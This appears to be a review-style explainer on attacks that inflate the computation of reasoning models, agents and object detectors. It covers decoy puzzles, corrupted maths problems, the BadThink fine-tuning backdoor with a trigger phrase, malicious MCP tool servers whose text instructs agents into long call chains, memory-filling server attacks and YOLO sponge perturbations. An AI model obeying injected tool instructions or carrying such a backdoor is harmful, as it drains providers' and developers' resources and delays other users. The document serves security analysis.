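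Training started with examples of suitably short puzzles and continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the generator for puzzles predicted to cause long reasoning and gave it nothing for puzzles over the length limit. A penalty for straying from the original model's writing kept the puzzles readable. Without a reward for variety, the generator produced nearly the same puzzle every time, which a provider could recognise and handle with little computation.

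The researchers tested the puzzles on ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In the strongest configuration, prompts averaged 181 tokens and responses averaged 18,759. Response length varied widely by model. Kimi K2, tested as a model without a reasoning stage, produced 2,688 tokens, GPT-5 produced 6,783, Claude 24,701 and MiniMax-M2 30,924. GPT-5 produced more tokens, 11,301, when given a long planted decoy instead of the trained puzzles.

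Even without reinforcement learning, the same generator wrote puzzles that drew 12,201 tokens on average, and training raised that figure by about 54 per cent. AIME problems copied from the 2024 competition drew 11,926. An honest customer who pastes in a competition problem may therefore cost the provider nearly two-thirds as much as an attacker, and any amplification factor for this attack depends heavily on which questions count as ordinary.

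It is often unclear whether these puzzles have correct answers. The examples that started the training included puzzles with contradictory constraints, which may have no solution. Some responses also ran close to the maximum length. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 model averaged 32,530 tokens with one version of the attack, and a response cut off at the limit may never reach an answer. The experiments address four questions, about token counts, the training signal, detection and server load, but do not address whether the answers were right. This makes little difference to an attacker with a subscription, but it means that the results are evidence of a denial-of-service attack, not evidence about whether such an attack would leave a user's correct answer unchanged.

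### Problems with damaged logic

Wang and colleagues start from maths problems that make sense. Their program splits each problem into its premises and its final question, then modifies the problems with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly keeps the best candidates, recombines them and makes random changes. The algorithm can exchange the questions of two problems, swap or delete premises, or insert a premise from elsewhere. The researchers call it hierarchical because it works on both whole questions and single premises.

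In one example, the original problem gives the number of roses in a vase before and after some changes and asks how many roses a woman cut. After several rounds, the problem includes a sentence about a man selling pastries and asks how many pencils and crayons the woman has. Each sentence is readable, but the question can't be answered from the premises. When one interpretation fails, the model tries another.

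The search scores each candidate on how long the response is and how often it uses words of hesitation, such as "wait" or "perhaps". Wang and colleagues argue that counting these words guides the search better than length alone, but their results only partly support this. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, responses averaged 1,535 tokens when the search used length alone, 3,646 with one weighting of the two scores, and 567 with an even weighting.

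The table shows average response length in tokens on three maths benchmarks. Each cell gives the figures for the original problems, for versions in which an earlier study removed a premise by hand, and for the evolved problems.

| Model | SVAMP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 202 / 2,319 / 3,589 | 343 / 3,093 / 4,121 | 355 / 4,323 / 8,817 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 634 / 2,231 / 5,447 | 765 / 1,521 / 4,082 | 3,618 / 7,184 / 13,007 |
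| o3 | 239 / 620 / 3,346 | 367 / 1,038 / 1,405 | 416 / 1,177 / 1,618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 455 / 380 / 594 | 530 / 409 / 987 | 2,889 / 8,043 / 12,147 |

Removing one premise made DeepSeek-R1's output 9 to 12 times as long, which means much of the effect requires no search. Gemini's responses, however, became shorter on the two easier benchmarks when a premise was missing, which suggests that reasoning does not inevitably lead to overthinking.

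The paper's headline figure, a 26.1-fold increase, compares the longest response to any evolved problem (12,206 tokens, from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH) with the longest response to any original one (467 tokens). The averages for the same model and benchmark give a similar factor of 25. Both factors depend on an unusually low baseline. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 355 tokens on original MATH problems in this experiment but 1,259 in a later one in the same paper. Against the later baseline, responses to the evolved problems would be about 7 times as long. Across ten repeated runs with different starting problems, the average increase was about 8-fold on MATH and 11-fold on each of the other two benchmarks. The evolved problems drew longer responses than both comparison sets in every run, so the effect is reliable even if the factor of 26 is not typical.

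The search needs about sixty queries to the target model. An attacker can avoid these queries by evolving the problems on a smaller model instead. Problems evolved on Qwen3-14B raised o3's average token count on SVAMP from 117 to 825, and DeepSeek-R1's from 685 to 2,475.

Wang and colleagues measure length but not correctness. They could not have compared many of the answers with the original ones, because many of the evolved problems ask about something the story doesn't cover, such as crayons in a story about roses. Some keep their premises and question intact and can still be answered. The attack suits someone who sends their own prompts, because using it on another person's query would replace the question that person wanted answered.

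### Long reasoning as a trained habit

The attacks so far depend on what a model reads when it answers. An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. Earlier backdoors for reasoning models mostly aimed to produce wrong answers. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a backdoor designed to lengthen reasoning without changing the answer.

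The attacker can alter part of the data used for fine-tuning, but not the model's design, the training procedure or the system that later runs the model. Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose. The attacker could be someone who tampers with a public dataset, or an employee of a company that fine-tunes models for others.

Each normal training example has a question, a worked solution and an answer. In a poisoned example, the attacker adds the trigger to the question and a long passage to the start of the solution, but leaves the original solution and answer unchanged. The passage has to sound relevant and fluent without adding any step to the argument. A separate language model refines it over several rounds, as in Kumar and colleagues' search for decoys, but here the passage is scored on relevance and fluency and must meet a minimum length.

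With this construction, the model learns to write a long preamble when it sees the trigger and then to solve the problem as usual, which helps explain how the answer can stay the same. A simpler version repeats the original solution several times with linking phrases in between. This also lengthens the reasoning, but a monitoring program can notice repetition more easily.

The trigger is a polite request to recheck the reasoning, phrased in uncommon words so that users are unlikely to type it by accident and set off the backdoor. A nonsense string would also be rare in normal use, but it would stand out to a filter. Because the phrase asks for more checking, it might also lengthen the reasoning of a model that hasn't been poisoned. Testing an unpoisoned model on the same phrase separates the effect of the wording from that of the backdoor.

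Formally, let *F* be the clean model, *F′* the poisoned one, *x* a question and *x* + *t* the same question with the trigger. The attacker wants two things:

- Without the trigger, *F′*(*x*) gives the same answer as *F*(*x*) as often as possible.
- With the trigger, the average of *A* × *L* is as high as possible. *A* is 1 if *F′*(*x* + *t*) gives the same answer as *F*(*x*) and 0 otherwise. *L* is the length of the reasoning in *F′*(*x* + *t*) divided by its length in *F′*(*x*).

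Multiplying by *A* means that long reasoning adds nothing to the result when the answer changes. But *A* measures agreement with the clean model rather than correctness, so the poisoned model gets full credit for repeating the clean model's mistakes. *L* also compares the poisoned model with itself, so the formula would not detect poisoning that made the model slower on every question. The first condition measures only answers, and the second would show a smaller ratio because its baseline had grown.

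Liu, Li and colleagues tested six open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. They report that the trigger lengthened reasoning more than 17-fold on MATH-500, with minimal effect on accuracy, and that the poisoned models behaved normally without it. In one example, a question about a function took 310 reasoning tokens normally and 10,038 with the trigger, with the same final answer.

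The researchers poisoned between 10 and 40 per cent of the training examples. That would be easy for someone who controls a fine-tuning service, but much harder for a stranger contributing to a large public dataset. These tests do not show whether a few poisoned examples in a thousand would be enough.

### Access, persistence and what a defender can inspect

ExtendAttack is the easiest to carry out, since the attacker needs only an account and a short program to encode the text. The genetic algorithm requires about sixty queries or a smaller model to test prompts on, and ReasoningBomb requires an open-weight model and enough computing power to train a generator. For BadThink, someone has to poison the training data and someone has to put the trigger into a prompt later. If the attacker types the trigger into their own prompts, nobody else depends on those answers. Other users depend on the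 answers the model gives without the trigger, so a backdoor that damaged those answers would probably be noticed.

Crafted prompts lengthen reasoning only when the attacker sends them, and the provider can stop the attack by closing the attacker's account, at least until the attacker opens another. A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the model contains it. An operator who learns the trigger phrase can block it, but the trained behaviour remains, and a similar phrase might still set it off.

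The evidence of a prompt attack is in each request. An operator can see strings of encoded characters or a question unrelated to its premises, although a well-made puzzle may look like any other puzzle. The evidence of a backdoor is in the training data, where at least a tenth of the examples in these experiments contained the same odd request and an inflated solution. A company that fine-tunes its own model can search for such a pattern, but one that downloads a finished model or rents one through an API usually can't.

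Those companies can only test how the model behaves, and the usual tests would miss this backdoor. The sponge-poisoning attacks of 2022 and 2023 raised a model's energy use on ordinary inputs, so measuring its average energy use on a standard benchmark could reveal them. If BadThink works as intended, the same measurement would be normal unless a test question contained the trigger.

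## What does the extra reasoning cost a shared service?

Longer reasoning costs money and takes up capacity that other users need. The billing arrangement determines who pays. Whether other users wait longer depends on how the service shares its processors and memory, and on how busy it already is.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

A developer who builds an application on a commercial model usually pays the provider per token. If a planted page lengthens the model's reasoning, the developer's bill and the provider's revenue both rise. If the account has a spending limit or token quota, the attack can exhaust it and cut off the application's other users.

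If a company charges users a flat fee and rents its model by the token, extra reasoning raises its bill but not its revenue. If it runs the model itself, the extra reasoning uses computing capacity that could have served other customers.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts per-token fees with the energy and hardware costs of self-hosting a model. While a self-hosted machine has spare capacity, extra tokens cost its owner little more than electricity. Once it is fully used, the owner has to buy more hardware or make users wait.

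If 10,000 queries a day retrieved a planted page and each used 12,804 extra reasoning tokens, the average increase for o1 in Kumar and colleagues' five-question test, the service would use about 128 million extra tokens a day. At $10 per million tokens, the price they give for GPT-5, the attack would add about $1,280 a day, or about $38,400 over thirty days. Without the attack, reasoning for the same queries would cost about $75 a day.

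This calculation combines one model's token count with another's price. GPT-5's own increase in the tests ranged from about 3,000 to 15,000 tokens, depending on the planted text, which gives a cost of $300 to $1,500 a day. If only one query in a thousand retrieves the page, an application must receive ten million queries a day for 10,000 to be affected.

A model with a lower list price can cost more to use, because models differ in how much hidden reasoning they generate. In a Stanford and Berkeley study, the model with the lower list price cost more in practice in 21.8 per cent of paired comparisons, according to daily.dev, a news aggregator for developers.

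### How one slow request delays others

A server usually generates text for many requests at once, because a graphics processor doesn't take much longer to produce the next token for a whole batch than for a single request. In the simplest arrangement, the server waits for every request in the batch to finish before it starts another batch, so one very long response delays everyone. Modern servers use continuous batching, in which waiting requests replace finished ones after each token. A long response then occupies one place in the batch while short requests come and go in the others.

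The requests still share memory. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the server stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. Each request's cache grows with every token it generates, and the server normally frees it only when the request ends. In a model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, 12,804 extra tokens take up about 1.9 gigabytes. A graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory must hold the model's weights and every user's cache.

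When the cache is full, the server can make new requests wait or preempt a running one, removing it from the batch and its data from the processor's memory. To resume a preempted request, the server has to recompute the data or copy it back from slower memory. In their survey, Gu and colleagues point out that part of the harm from an attack on a shared server therefore falls on other customers.

Queues make the effect worse as a service approaches its capacity. If ordinary requests keep a service 60 per cent busy and a tenth of them start to need ten times as much work, the average work per request rises by a factor of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. Demand then reaches 1.9 × 60 = 114 per cent of capacity, and a backlog builds. After an hour, the backlog would take more than eight minutes to clear even if no new requests arrived. In practice, the queue would fill up or users would give up first.

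Demand in this example reaches full capacity when about 7.4 per cent of requests are ten times as heavy, but waiting times rise well before that. In a standard textbook model with one server and random arrival and service times, the average wait is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times the average service time, where *ρ* is the fraction of time the server is busy. The average wait is 1.5 service times when the server is busy 60 per cent of the time, 9 at 90 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent. The same number of extra tokens can therefore cause long delays at midday, when the server is busy, but go unnoticed at night.

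### Filling the server's memory

If continuous batching works well, an attacker who sends long-running prompts may mostly slow their own requests. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested this on vLLM, a widely used open-source server, running the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Their attack was LoopLLM, an earlier method that makes a model repeat itself instead of stopping. Even when 50 to 75 per cent of requests were malicious, ordinary users waited only about 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for their first token and about 7 per cent longer for each later token.

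The researchers then designed an attack on the server's memory, called Fill and Squeeze. In the Fill phase, requests with long outputs use up the cache. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival by default, so when the next one is too big for the free memory, smaller requests behind it also wait. In the Squeeze phase, short requests keep the memory at its limit, so the server repeatedly preempts and restores other people's requests. The attacker can't see how full the memory is but can estimate it from the timing of tokens in their own replies, because the processor reads the whole cache at every step and slows down as the cache fills.

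The table shows how many seconds, on average, ordinary users waited for their first token. Engorgio is another earlier attack that keeps a model from stopping, and ExtendAttack is Zhu and colleagues' method of encoding characters in a question.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
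| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

Wang and colleagues highlight increases of 75 times for Qwen3-8B and 742 times for Gemma3-12B, both with plain prompts. At the researchers' assumed token prices, each Fill and Squeeze run cost the attacker between 42 and 95 cents.

These results support the claim that pressure on memory matters more than output length alone, but they don't show that long outputs are harmless to other users. ExtendAttack, sent at fixed intervals regardless of the server's state, made users of the DeepSeek model wait 13 seconds, longer than Fill and Squeeze did with plain prompts. In a separate test on reasoning tasks, ExtendAttack alone raised the wait on Qwen3-8B to 20 seconds, and timing the requests to the server's memory raised it only to 28,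 probably because long reasoning can fill the cache without careful timing. Wang and colleagues' mathematical argument that output length does not delay other users assumes that memory is not under pressure.

The attack also depends on the server's configuration. The researchers used vLLM's default admission order and did not limit how much memory one customer could occupy. When they spread the model over four graphics processors instead of two, the waiting time fell substantially, and with eight the attack failed because ordinary traffic left it too little room. Heavy ordinary traffic helps the attacker by leaving less memory to fill. In simulations based on real traffic records, this cut the cost of the attack by 40 per cent.

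Fill and Squeeze doesn't alter ordinary users' prompts, so those users should get the same answers, only later. The researchers measured the delays but didn't check the answers.

### Sending easy images to an expensive model

Some services save money by trying a small model first. For example, a small model on a phone or camera classifies an image, and the device sends the image to a larger model in the cloud only if the small model's confidence is low. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on the decision to send an image to the cloud. They used image classifiers, not language models, but the queue for a shared cloud model behaves in much the same way for both.

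In their system, the small model takes 1.3 milliseconds per image and the cloud model takes 27.4. The device sends an image to the cloud if the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely answers is below 0.72. The attacker makes small changes to pixels to narrow this gap. In a test on 1,000 images, the share sent to the cloud rose from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent, which increased cloud demand by a factor of 2.16 with no increase in the number of requests. The factor could hardly have been higher, because nearly half the images already went to the cloud.

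That attacker had full access to the small model. Attackers with less access also raised demand:

- An attacker who saw only whether each image went to the cloud, and tried up to 30 random changes per image, raised demand 1.91 times.
- An attacker who prepared one fixed pattern in advance and added it to every image raised it 1.72 times.
- An attacker who tuned the changes on a different small model raised it 1.50 times.

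An attacker who can choose the images does not need to alter any pixels, because sending only images that are already hard for the small model has the same effect. Altering pixels matters when the attacker has to use a particular image.

To measure the harm to other users, Gu and colleagues simulated a queue using processing times measured on a real graphics processor. The system received 50 requests a second, half of them from the attacker, and the cloud could process about 36.5 images a second. Without the attack, the cloud was 63 per cent busy. With it, the cloud was completely busy, and the 99th-percentile latency for ordinary users' cloud requests, which one request in a hundred exceeds, rose more than tenfold, from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. When 40 per cent of requests were hostile, the cloud was 93 per cent busy and latency reached about 800 milliseconds.

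The 10.46-fold increase is for requests that arrive at random. Across four arrival patterns, the factor ranged from 2.26 to 12.8, almost entirely because the latency without an attack varied. That latency was 757 milliseconds when all the devices sent their images at the same moments, and 133 milliseconds when they sent them at regular but staggered times. Under attack, the latency was between 1,643 and 1,737 milliseconds for all four patterns, because the simulated queue held at most 64 requests and processing 64 images takes about 1.75 seconds. With more hostile traffic, the cloud turned requests away instead of making them wait longer. The simulation left out network delays and processed images one at a time, so the figures for a real service could be quite different.

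GateDrain does not preserve answers for the attacker's altered images. On the 999 images that the attack sent to the cloud, a separately trained cloud model was 90.6 per cent accurate with the originals and 82.4 per cent accurate with the altered versions. The small model's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 28.8 per cent on the full set of 1,000, though the service used almost none of the small model's answers under attack. Other users' images were unaltered, so the cloud model would give the same answers for them, but later, unless the service rejected them because its queue was full.

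### Tools that demand long chains of calls

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often by calling outside tools such as a calendar or a currency converter. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server describes each tool in text and returns results when the agent calls it. In Beyond Max Tokens, the attacker runs one of these servers but can't change the model, the agent's software or the user's request. The attack starts only when the agent calls the tool for an ordinary purpose.

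The attacker rewrites the tool's input descriptions and the messages the tool sends back. The attacker uses the new text to tell the agent that the job has several stages and that each call must include a long piece of filler. After each call, the server reports progress and requests the next one. If the agent shortens the filler, the server requests it again. After the last stage, the server returns the same result as the original tool, and the agent can finish the task. A limit on the length of a single response doesn't stop this, because each call is a new response. With a limit of *M* tokens per response, the agent can generate up to *nM* tokens over *n* responses.

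Zhou and colleagues tested six open-weight models on simple requests from two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench (261 requests) and BFCL (203). They built a server for each tool and searched for small wording changes that made the agent follow the stages more reliably. The table shows average output tokens per request with the original and the altered tool. The success columns show the percentage of requests the agent completed with the original tool, then the percentage on which the attack succeeded.

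| Model | ToolBench tokens | ToolBench success | BFCL tokens | BFCL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 → 81,830 | 98.1 → 96.2 | 195 → 77,052 | 100.0 → 93.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 638 → 65,273 | 94.6 → 80.5 | 770 → 67,585 | 98.5 → 82.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 | 95.0 → 83.1 | 389 → 67,656 | 88.8 → 83.3 |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 | 90.8 → 81.2 | 87 → 57,255 | 83.8 → 78.2 |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 | 86.6 → 78.9 | 157 → 68,464 | 95.4 → 76.3 |
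| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 | 90.4 → 84.3 | 950 → 90,298 | 98.0 → 92.4 |

The largest increase, 658 times, is for Mistral Large on BFCL, where the model used only 87 tokens without the attack. The smallest is about 66 times. Zhou and colleagues describe these as increases in cost, but they count only output tokens. An agent also rereads its growing history at each step, so the actual bill would include more input tokens. At ten dollars per million output tokens, the extra output for Mistral Large costs about 57 cents per request, compared with less than a tenth of a cent for the original output.

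An attack counted as successful only if the agent made the long chain of calls and its final answer met the user's goal. The attack success rate was 1.9 to 19.1 percentage points below the task completion rate with the original tool. Task completion under attack may have fallen less, because a correct answer without the long chain counted as a failed attack. The claim that tasks still succeed is therefore broadly right for Llama 3.3 on ToolBench but less certain for the models with larger gaps.

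A bigger weakness is how success was judged. The researchers define success as an answer that achieves the user's goal, but they don't say who or what judged the answers. The tools also returned fixed placeholder values instead of live data, so the test shows whether an agent could still use a result after a long detour, not whether the result was true. Each request needed only one tool, and a longer task would give the agent more chances to lose track of its purpose.

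The altered tools also slowed other work on the same machine. Peak cache occupancy, typically below 1 per cent without the attack, rose to between 35 and 74 per cent. An ordinary workload running alongside the attack lost about half its speed on average, and in the worst case its speed fell from 4,001 to 1,417 tokens a second. For comparison, the researchers put a decoy problem like those of Kumar and colleagues into the user's request. This slowed the ordinary workload by less than 3 per cent, if at all, for three of the six models. For the other three, the largest slowdowns were about 10 per cent (Qwen3-32B), 15 per cent (GLM-4.5-Air) and 20 per cent (Mistral Large).

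### "Unbounded consumption" and real incidents

OWASP, a community project that publishes security guidance for software developers, classes these risks under *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The category covers applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model. The possible harms include denial of service, financial loss, and theft of a model through repeated queries, though the theft doesn't involve slowing the model down.

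Two of the category's examples resemble the attacks described here. "Resource-intensive queries" are unusually demanding inputs that use up processing time. "Denial of wallet" means running up a victim's bill on a service that charges by use. OWASP describes this as involving a high volume of operations, but a planted puzzle or an altered tool can produce a large bill from a modest number of requests.

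OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its ranking in August 2026. According to the security company Invicti, unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and its description now emphasises the use of reasoning models to drain resources and the imbalance between the attacker's cost and the victim's. OWASP says the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents, but the ranking also reflects a vote, so sixth place does not show how many of those incidents involved slowdowns.

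The public cases that these sources cite are only loosely related. OWASP's 2025 entry describes an incident at Sourcegraph, a code-search company, as manipulation of API limits and denial of service. Changing a customer's limits is a different method from making each request use more computation. Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource consumption threats mentions disruptions to DeepSeek's service after the launch of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It attributes them to heavy traffic and underestimated reasoning costs, not to an attack, but its only source is a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.

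Neither case documents an attacker who slowed a live service while its answers stayed correct. The measurements of such attacks come from researchers' own experiments, some on commercial models. A real attack could be hard to recognise, because an operator who sees a higher bill and no complaints about the answers may assume the bill rose because of growing use.

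## How can an image slow an object detector?

An attacker can slow an object detector by altering an image so that the detector produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects in the scene. The neural network takes about as long as before, and the extra time goes into non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicate boxes. The extra boxes often reach the output, so it is harder to slow a detector without also making its answer wrong than it is with a reasoning model, whose extra tokens can stay hidden.

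### From raw predictions to final boxes

Most of this research concerns YOLO, a family of fast detectors that find and classify objects in one pass through a network. YOLO makes a fixed number of predictions per image. For YOLOv5 and images of 640 by 640 pixels, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, give the number as 25,200. Each prediction consists of a box, a score for how likely the box is to contain any object, and a probability for each class, such as car or person. Most predictions have low scores because they cover empty background. The software then takes four steps:

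1. **Filter.** It discards predictions whose object score is below a threshold, 0.25 by default. It then multiplies the object score by the highest class probability and discards predictions for which the product is below the same threshold. The rest are the candidate boxes.
2. **Sort.** It puts the candidates in order of confidence.
3. **Compare.** It measures how much the boxes overlap by dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. If two boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67.
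4. **Remove.** It takes the most confident box and deletes every other box of the same class whose overlap with it exceeds a second threshold, 0.45 by default. It then does the same with the next surviving box, until none are left to check.

YOLOv5 can produce at most 25,200 predictions, so an attack raises the confidence of background predictions to make thousands more pass the filter. Researchers call these false detections phantom objects.

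The time that non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes to compare candidate boxes and remove duplicates depends much more on how many boxes enter than on how many survive. Chen and colleagues timed NMS on synthetic boxes using a Jetson NX, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as robots and cameras. For the same number of candidates, NMS took about twice as long when every box survived as when all the boxes were identical and only one survived. Adding candidates increased the time by up to 20 times. They model the time as *s*(*n*² + *mn*), where *n* is the number of candidates, *m* is the number of survivors, and *s* is a constant for the hardware.

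By this formula, an attacker could place thousands of boxes on top of real objects, where NMS would delete them, and still get about half the maximum slowdown with few false detections in the output. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can't Slow me Down* that creating phantoms in the background takes smaller pixel changes than creating them on real objects. The main attacks fill the empty parts of the image, where often no real box suppresses the phantoms.

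### Why 36,000 times as many pairs take only 18 times as long

*n* candidates make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Xia, Gao and Shi (2026), in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, tested an attack called Groundswell on a small version of YOLOv5. Ordinary street images produced 101 candidates, or 5,050 pairs. The strongest setting of the attack produced 19,000 candidates, or about 180 million pairs, nearly 36,000 times as many. Yet the total time per image on a desktop graphics card, an RTX 3090, rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. (The paper's text describes a more than 300-fold rise in candidates and a 250 per cent rise in time. As Gu and colleagues point out, its table gives 188-fold and 2.7-fold.)

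One reason is that NMS took only 1.7 of the original 15.2 milliseconds on ordinary images. The other 13.5 went on work that does not depend on the number of candidates. Under attack, NMS took 30.7 milliseconds, about 18 times as long. The time for the other work should have stayed constant, but it varied between 10.7 and 14.6 milliseconds across the tests of this model, so differences of two or three milliseconds between attacks may be measurement noise.

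NMS also has a fixed overhead, because starting an operation on a graphics processor takes time however little data there is. Under attack, the processor handled about 6 billion pairs a second. At that speed, 5,050 pairs would take less than a microsecond, so nearly all of the 1.7 milliseconds on an ordinary image was overhead. Chen and colleagues describe the time as flat until the number of candidates reaches a threshold that depends on the processor, and quadratic after that.

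A graphics processor can compare 180 million pairs in about 30 milliseconds because it compares many at once. This reduces the average time per comparison but does not change how the number of comparisons grows.

The bottleneck also differs between machines. In the implementation that Wang and colleagues studied, the graphics processor filters, sorts and compares the boxes, while the central processor (CPU) deletes the duplicates, so data has to move between the two. The researchers model the time for NMS as

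*αn*²/*S* + *βn*/*B*,

where *S* is the speed at which the graphics processor compares boxes, *B* is the bandwidth between the two processors, and *α* and *β* are constants. On small Jetson boards, which have few processing cores, the comparisons are the main limit. Desktop cards make comparisons quickly but spend most of the time moving data. CPUs were the slowest when they ran the whole step.

### Phantom Sponges and Overload

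The first well-known attack on NMS, Daedalus, was designed mainly to fill the output with false detections. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2023) designed an attack to slow the detector while keeping its original detections. The attack adds the same pattern of pixel changes, called a universal perturbation, to every image. The attacker computes this pattern in advance, which suits an attack on a moving camera because there is little time to compute a new one for each frame.

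To find the pattern, the attacker repeatedly adjusts it to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far it is from meeting the attacker's goals. The loss has three terms:

- The confidence term pushes background predictions past the filter.
- The area term makes the phantom boxes smaller, which leaves room for more of them and reduces their overlap.
- The preservation term uses the overlap between boxes to keep the original objects detected. The attacker can give it more weight to preserve more objects, at the cost of some delay.

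The experiments tested YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 on three sets of driving and traffic-sign images and one set of general photographs. *Phantom Sponges* describes these versions as similar enough for an attacker to train a pattern on one model or several at once.

In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) used a changed area term and reported a 550 per cent increase in NMS time on the small YOLOv5. NMS is only one step in detection, so if it normally takes 1.7 of 15.2 milliseconds, as in the tests by Xia and colleagues, the same increase would lengthen the total time by about 60 per cent.

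Overload drops the area and preservation terms and only raises confidence. Chen and colleagues argue that overlap terms add little delay and that tracking every pair of boxes makes the attack require a lot of computation. Their method divides the image into a grid and focuses on cells that have few detections and can still yield more. It computes a separate pattern for each image and needs full access to the model.

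The attack was tested on a Jetson NX with the "small" and "nano" versions of YOLOv5 and 1,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. With the small model, ordinary images took a median of 16.4 milliseconds, and attacked images took about 13 times as long, or roughly 213 milliseconds. With the nano model, ordinary images took a median of 11.5 milliseconds, and attacked images took about 11 times as long, or roughly 127 milliseconds. More than 90 per cent of the attacked images produced over 20,000 phantoms with the small model, close to the maximum of 25,200.

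The small version of YOLOv5 takes about the same time on ordinary images in both studies, 16.4 milliseconds on the Jetson and 15.2 on the RTX 3090. With about 20,000 candidates, however, the Jetson slowed 13-fold and the RTX 3090 less than 3-fold. The studies also used different software, but the contrast fits Wang and colleagues' finding that small processors are slow at the comparisons.

Overload's loss has no term for preserving the original detections, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that latency attacks indirectly cause wrong predictions. Xia and colleagues adapted Overload to use one pattern for all images and tested it on street images, where the detector found only 4.5 per cent of the objects it had found before. Overload was not designed to use a single pattern, so the original version may preserve more detections.

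### How many real objects the detector still finds

Groundswell is designed to preserve detections by altering only the areas above and below a middle band of the image. In pictures from a car's camera, the top is mostly sky and the bottom mostly road. Xia and colleagues checked 2,000 images from BDD, a collection of driving scenes, and found that a middle band covering 30 per cent of the picture contained over 71 per cent of the objects. The attacker chooses what share of the original objects the unaltered band should contain, and training widens or narrows the band to match.

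The table shows the results for the small YOLOv5 on the RTX 3090. Recall is the percentage of objects detected in the original images that the detector still finds in the altered ones. For Groundswell, the setting is the target share of objects inside the band, and for Phantom Sponges, it is the weight on the preservation term.

| Attack | Setting | Candidates | NMS time (ms) | Total time (ms) | Recall (%) |
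|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 101 | 1.7 | 15.2 | 100 |
| Groundswell | 0 | 19,000 | 30.7 | 41.4 | 18.1 |
| Groundswell | 0.4 | 17,300 | 23.8 | 38.4 | 38.2 |
| Groundswell | 0.8 | 13,000 | 11.6 | 24.0 | 64.3 |
| Phantom Sponges | 0 | 18,900 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 18.0 |
| Phantom Sponges | 0.2 | 15,500 | 16.9 | 29.3 | 45.6 |
| Phantom Sponges | 0.3 | 13,300 | 12.8 | 24.9 | 62.9 |

Raising Groundswell's recall from 18 to 64 per cent cut the added time by two-thirds, from 26.2 to 8.8 milliseconds. The number of candidates fell by less than a third, but NMS time fell much further because it depends on the number of pairs of candidates.

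Even the stealthiest setting made the detector miss more than a third of the objects it had found before. Recall also ignores false detections, so an image could score 100 per cent even if the detector also reported many cars that don't exist. None of these settings preserves the detector's answers by the task's own measure. Xia and colleagues call the attack stealthy because it preserves more detections than its most aggressive setting does, which is a much weaker claim than researchers make for planted puzzles.

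The 0.8 setting leaves untouched a band containing about 80 per cent of the original objects, but recall is only 64 per cent. The detector must therefore miss some objects whose pixels the attacker has not changed. This may be because the network uses an object's surroundings to recognise it, or because NMS deletes a real box when it overlaps a more confident phantom of the same class. The attack gives all its phantoms class 2, which is "car" in YOLO's standard list, so they could cause NMS to delete boxes around real cars. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

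Groundswell and Phantom Sponges offer nearly the same trade-off on this model. At about 64 per cent recall, their total times differ by less than a millisecond. Groundswell has a clearer advantage in preparation. Each round of training takes about 50 seconds, compared with 250 for Phantom Sponges, with half the processor use.

Newer detectors slowed down less. At the most aggressive setting, the small YOLOv8 slowed from 12.8 to 18.2 milliseconds with 21 per cent recall, and the small YOLOv11 slowed from 15.3 to 20.9 milliseconds with 9 per cent recall. At the 0.8 setting, YOLOv8 took 14.2 milliseconds, an increase of 1.4 milliseconds that is probably within measurement noise.

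The slowdown also depended on the graphics card, so a single figure for it would be misleading. With the same pattern at the 0.8 setting, YOLOv5 took 1.6 times as long on the RTX 3090, 2.2 times as long on an RTX 4080 (19.2 milliseconds, up from 8.6) and 2.8 times as long on an RTX 3080 (29.3 milliseconds, up from 10.5).

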